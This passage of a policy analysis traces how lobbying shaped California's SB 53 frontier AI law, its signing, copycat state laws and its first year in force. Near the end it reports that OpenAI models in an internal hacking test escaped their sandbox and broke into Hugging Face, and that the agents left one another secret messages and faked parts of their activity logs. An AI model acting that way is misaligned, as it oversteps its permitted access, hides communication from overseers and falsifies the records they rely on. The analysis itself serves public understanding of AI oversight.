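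In their July and September letters, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected that a developer might not know all the facts by the 15-day reporting deadline. The final text addresses this by letting developers amend their reports. The first report also needs only the date, why the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The September letter repeated the July complaint almost word for word without mentioning the new right to amend.

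The Business Software Alliance asked whether a developer "discovers" an incident when it first suspects one, when it reasonably believes one has occurred, or when it has confirmed it. The law leaves this open, so a developer could delay its report by weeks while it waits for confirmation and still argue that it met the deadline.

### Whistleblowers

The July 8 text protected a large developer's employees if they had reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a catastrophic risk or broke the new law. Its definition of employees included contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. It also stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assessed these risks for them.

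The three trade groups feared that people would abuse the whistleblower protections and harm developers' trade secrets and reputations. They also thought that calling contractors "employees" could cause confusion about their legal status. In their July letter, they proposed protecting both employees and contractors under a new term, "covered person".

Wiener instead removed contractors altogether, going further than the joint letter had asked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this ended protection for outside auditors and *red-teamers*, who test models by trying to make them misbehave. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety,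 or that the law has been violated.

#### Did existing law suffice?

In September the groups argued that California's whistleblower laws were already robust and that AI did not need its own. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Neither law is a good fit for AI risks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen endangers the public without making the developer's office an unsafe workplace.

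The groups wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley covers "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". Later in the same paragraph they criticized almost identical wording in SB 53 as "inherently subjective".

The more relevant law is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. The groups considered this limit a strength because it makes clear which reports are protected. The Working Group considered it a gap because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal.

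SB 53 closes part of this gap even without its whistleblower chapter. Large frontier developers must comply with their frameworks, so a breach is now illegal and any employee can report it under section 1102.5. This makes the groups' argument stronger than it first appears. But section 1102.5 doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, such as one the developer didn't anticipate in its framework.

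The separate whistleblower system survived, but it leaves out many of the people who might discover such a danger at a large frontier developer. SB 53 protects a safety evaluator on the staff who reports one, but probably not a product engineer, whose job doesn't include handling these risks. It doesn't protect an outside red-teamer either.

The law gives the employees it covers substantial protection. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made a report. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through either a workplace notice or a yearly written one, though the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described both as required. Employees can also sue without waiting for the Attorney General, and can recover legal fees if they win. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned developers in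 *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that these provisions could increase their legal and reputational risk.

### Fines and the right to cure

The July 8 text left the size of the fines blank. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked for at least 60 days to cure a violation before a fine, and for enforcement to focus on material failures instead of paperwork errors. The July 16 amendments met them partway, with fines that depended on danger and knowledge:

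| Violation | Maximum under the July 16 amendments | Maximum under the September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material danger | $10,000, with 30 days to cure a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without material danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

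Danger here means a risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. A developer that missed a publication deadline could have cured the violation just by publishing the document.

The September 5 text has neither the penalty tiers nor the right to cure violations. The committee listed the cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the bill's concessions to opponents, but did not mention the lost cure period. The cut benefited only repeat offenders who knowingly created a danger, while the maximum fine for an innocent late filing rose from $10,000 to $1 million.

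The groups were therefore right to complain in September about a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error. But they overstated the danger, because the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation and the Attorney General has to go to court to collect it. A short cure period for late documents would have done the public little harm. A cure period would make less sense for incident reports, since a developer could ignore the deadline until the state found out.

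Latham & Watkins called the penalties "steep", but the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million. The framework duties are more likely to influence such a company through publicity or fines for multiple violations than through any single fine.

#### False statements

The July 8 text banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer knew they were false. The three groups wanted the ban to cover only intentional falsehoods, or at most intentional and reckless ones. The final text instead exempts a statement only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

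Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and the claim proves false. If the developer tested the model thoroughly and believed the results, the exemption applies. If its own tests showed the opposite, it would be liable under either version. The two versions differ if the developer sincerely believed the claim but carelessly tested too little. The law allows a fine in that case, whereas the groups' wording would have excused the developer unless its carelessness amounted to recklessness.

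| Demand | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about safety practices | Framework describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Granted |
| Model cards instead of a transparency report | A model card can serve as the report | Largely granted |
| Broader redactions, without justification | Rules almost unchanged | Refused |
| No mandatory audits (BSA and CTA) | No audits | Granted |
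| Fewer reportable incidents | Most types require actual harm | Granted |
| More flexible incident deadline | Still 15 days, but developers can amend reports | Partly granted |
| Contractors not to count as employees | No protection for contractors | Granted, and went further than the joint letter asked |
| No separate whistleblower law for AI | Separate law for staff responsible for these risks | Refused |
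| At least 60 days to cure violations | No right to cure | Refused, after a limited 30-day version in July |
| Ban only intentional or reckless false statements | Exempts statements that are both honest and reasonable | Partly granted |

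## Appeals to the governor, the signing and the law since

In their joint letters, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet mostly told Wiener how to change SB 53. Those who appealed to Newsom in August 2025 objected instead that the rules for frontier models should be national.

### The patchwork argument

On August 12 the Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him in their current form. The others dealt with high-risk automated decisions, the origin of AI-generated content, automated decisions at work and AI in health care. The association acknowledged that Wiener had engaged with industry, but argued that a technology of such "national strategic importance" was a federal matter. It pointed to New York's RAISE Act and wrote that a patchwork of state laws would only hold back useful AI.

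The association also warned Newsom that signing any of the five bills would probably lower California's place in its U.S. Innovation Scorecard, which ranks states by how well they treat technology startups. The association compiles the scorecard itself, so the warning was more about how it would rate the state than about economic harm. Newsom signed at least two of the five, SB 53 and the bill on AI-generated content.

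OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom the day before, without naming SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies, unlike a state, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is probably true, but SB 53 doesn't require the state to test anything. Lehane also wrote that the European code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, SB 53 would add fairly little to what a company that had signed the code already had to do. A federal testing agreement would not by itself oblige a company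 to publish a safety framework or protect an employee who reports a danger.

Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly to the precedent. In remarks to Reuters quoted in Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, he warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups lacked the resources to navigate. Few startups come near SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the law hardly burdened them. But another state could set a much lower threshold, and SB 53 did not protect them from that.

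Anthropic (2025) agreed that federal rules would be best but endorsed SB 53 on September 8, arguing that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". This seems the better argument while Congress does nothing, because the patchwork complaint depends on comparing state laws with a national law, and in 2025 the alternative to SB 53 was no law.

Two provisions of SB 53 partly address the complaint. Cal OES may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if it is at least as strict and is intended to reduce catastrophic risk. The law also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models separately, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the concessions to opponents. Neither provision can prevent other states from passing different laws, and the federal provision covers only incident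 reports, which is much less than OpenAI wanted.

### Who asked for the September amendments?

The committee said the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" but did not identify which opponents had influenced the changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had held talks with TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical assistance.

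It is hard to trace individual edits to the people who requested them. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who was involved in individual edits. The newspaper's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that its reporter also requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows but does not require it to withhold them. The letters are therefore the easiest part of the lobbying to study, and they could be wrongly credited with changes that somebody requested in a meeting.

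On August 27, two days before the Appropriations Committee voted, Wiener said he was negotiating with technology opponents, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The committee decides in private which costly bills survive, and San Francisco Public Press reported that its amendment weakened SB 53. But most of the narrowing appeared on September 5, a week after the committee voted. The committee could have caused those changes only if its members had reached an understanding with Wiener that he later wrote into the bill.

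Some of the amendments fit company lobbying better than they fit the joint letters:

- **Whistleblowers.** Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaks of proprietary information and bad publicity. On contractors, the final text went further than the joint letter had asked.
- **The revenue threshold.** The joint letters opposed any test of developer size. Lehane, by contrast, had asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear, and Anthropic praised the bill's exemption for startups three days after the threshold rose to $500 million.
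- **Detail in disclosures.** Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* cites a Politico report that Wiener reduced the detail required of companies partly at the technology industry's behest. Anthropic is an unlikely source of this request, since its endorsement called for more detail about tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power that the amendments had just taken from the Attorney General.

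CTA and BSA attacked the audit requirements in August. In early 2026, Wiener predicted that such requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that he also saw Newsom as an obstacle and thought the governor would not have signed a bill containing them.

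Newsom had more leverage than any trade group because he could veto the bill. Wiener thanked him on signing day for "working with us to refine the legislation". Ten months later, in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he described working with the governor on a meaningful bill "that he would sign". The governor's influence is difficult to separate from that of the trade groups. If Newsom wanted the industry to be less hostile before he signed, Wiener had a reason to satisfy the groups even if he found the arguments in their letters weak.

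#### Companies and money

Reporters disagreed about how openly the large developers fought the bill. Government Technology called Meta and OpenAI two of the bill's most vocal opponents. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, cited Politico in reporting that the resistance came from lobbying groups and that those companies did not oppose the bill publicly. The second account fits the documents better, because OpenAI did not mention SB 53 in its letter and Meta welcomed the law after Newsom signed it.

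A company could also stay quiet while its trade association objected. Gizmodo noted that CTA and the Chamber of Progress have members such as Amazon, Google and Meta. For those companies, at least, it may be artificial to separate the associations' influence from the companies' own.

Tech companies and investors put a lot of money into politics around the time of the dispute, but little of it can be tied to SB 53. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Two new super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, were also formed before the September amendments. Meta created one for California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the other, Leading the Future. These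 committees pay for election campaigns, so their millions don't measure lobbying on the bill, although legislators may well have noticed the money.

Lobbying reports would not settle the matter either. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to disclose their total payments each quarter and the bills they worked on, but not the amount spent on each. CalChamber lobbies on many bills unrelated to AI.

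### The signing

On September 24, Encode (2025) and more than 20 other groups urged Newsom to sign the bill, arguing that similar rules could have prevented much of the harm that social media did to young people. Like some of the opponents' appeals, theirs did not fully reflect the amendments. One passage said developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, but under the September 5 text they would report to Cal OES.

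Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. His two main reasons, given in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), were that the bill built on the report he had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 and that California could offer a blueprint while there were no national AI safety standards. He also accepted part of the patchwork argument, writing that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, the Legislature should align state law with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying elsewhere that the bill "does a little, not enough".

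The Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the bill, still described "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship, IAPP reported. That description is hard to reconcile with a law that applies to a handful of companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, also an opponent, was milder. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, promised to keep working with the governor and legislators to avoid "undue burdens" on innovative companies. Meta called the law "a positive step" in the same article, and Anthropic said it was proud to have worked with Wiener.

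Two weeks later, CCIA (2025) said it was still concerned about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and the law on AI-generated content, but most of its statement was about two other bills, which it asked Newsom to veto.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

Within three months, some of the law's critics were urging New York to match it. The state's Legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which set much higher fines than SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. According to San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied her to bring it into line with SB 53. The newspaper cites a City & State New York report that Hochul then sent legislators a draft replacing their entire bill with text copied almost word for word from California's.

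The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted, and Hochul signed a compromise in December. The newspaper concluded that they had preserved the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions. That is only partly right, judging by the terms Hochul's office announced:

| | RAISE Act as the Legislature passed it | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
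| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

New York kept its faster deadline and gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, but the fines ended up much closer to California's.

A company that already has to obey one state's law has good reason to want the next state to copy it, so OpenAI's lobbying in New York does not mean that it had come to like SB 53. The trade associations' statements after the signing contain no similar endorsement.

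Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. McCune was right that other states would follow California, but so far the three laws look more like versions of one design than 50 incompatible regimes. A large developer can handle differences such as New York's shorter deadline by meeting the stricter rule.

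President Trump used an executive order to try to stop states from regulating AI. An early draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In the order he signed on December 11, 2025, he told the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. The order's stated aim was to prevent "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". This is very close to McCune's wording, which shows that the argument had spread but doesn't establish who brought it to the White House.

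An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Congress has not replaced it, and the country had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. That month Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that federal regulation was still the better way.

### The first year in force

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

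She had raised this at the hearing after a serious incident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The September 2025 amendments probably made the difference, because they removed financial damage as a ground for reporting a loss of control. A company has to pay to investigate a break-in and secure its systems.

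Snow's conclusion is open to argument even under the final law, which makes some deception by a model reportable before it does any harm. Mission Local reported that the research organization METR found OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. It is harder to tell whether the episode showed the materially higher catastrophic risk that makes deception reportable, and the law gives no method for deciding that.

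Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

OpenAI responded in August by proposing a stronger SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, who thought such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors but might be necessary anyway. The $500 million threshold would reduce this problem if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers.

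California lawmakers have also returned to independent audits. In June, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reported on proposed standards for outside assessments of AI systems. By September the state had adopted standards that the governor's office called the first of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Agreed standards would remove one of BSA's better objections to the audits in SB 53, which was that auditors had nothing to measure against.

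Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that in October legislators questioned AI executives and called for broader safeguards. On December 7, Washenko (2026) described a new bill, the Assure Act, in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The bill would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the development process.

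*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, called SB 53 "a critical first step" but recommended that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the Working Group and has since joined Anthropic.

### Checking the predictions

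The Consumer Technology Association predicted that SB 53 would "drive innovation out of California", but it was writing about an earlier version that required audits, so the forecast can't be tested now. OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco in 2026. It is not clear that leaving would have helped them, since the law's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company is based.

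The warning that safety documents would help attackers is harder to check, because attackers have no reason to reveal what they read beforehand. The Hugging Face hack does not support the warning, because the attack came from OpenAI's own models.

No fine for a paperwork error appears to have become public. In August, Bauer-Kahan complained that the state could not tell whether companies were complying at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in November 2025, pointing out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the Attorney General to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

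BSA had feared that trivial incident reports would bury the important ones. In the best-known case so far, the state did not require a report of a serious incident. Cal OES's first anonymized summary, due January 1, 2027, should give a clearer picture of how many reports it has received. The Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day.
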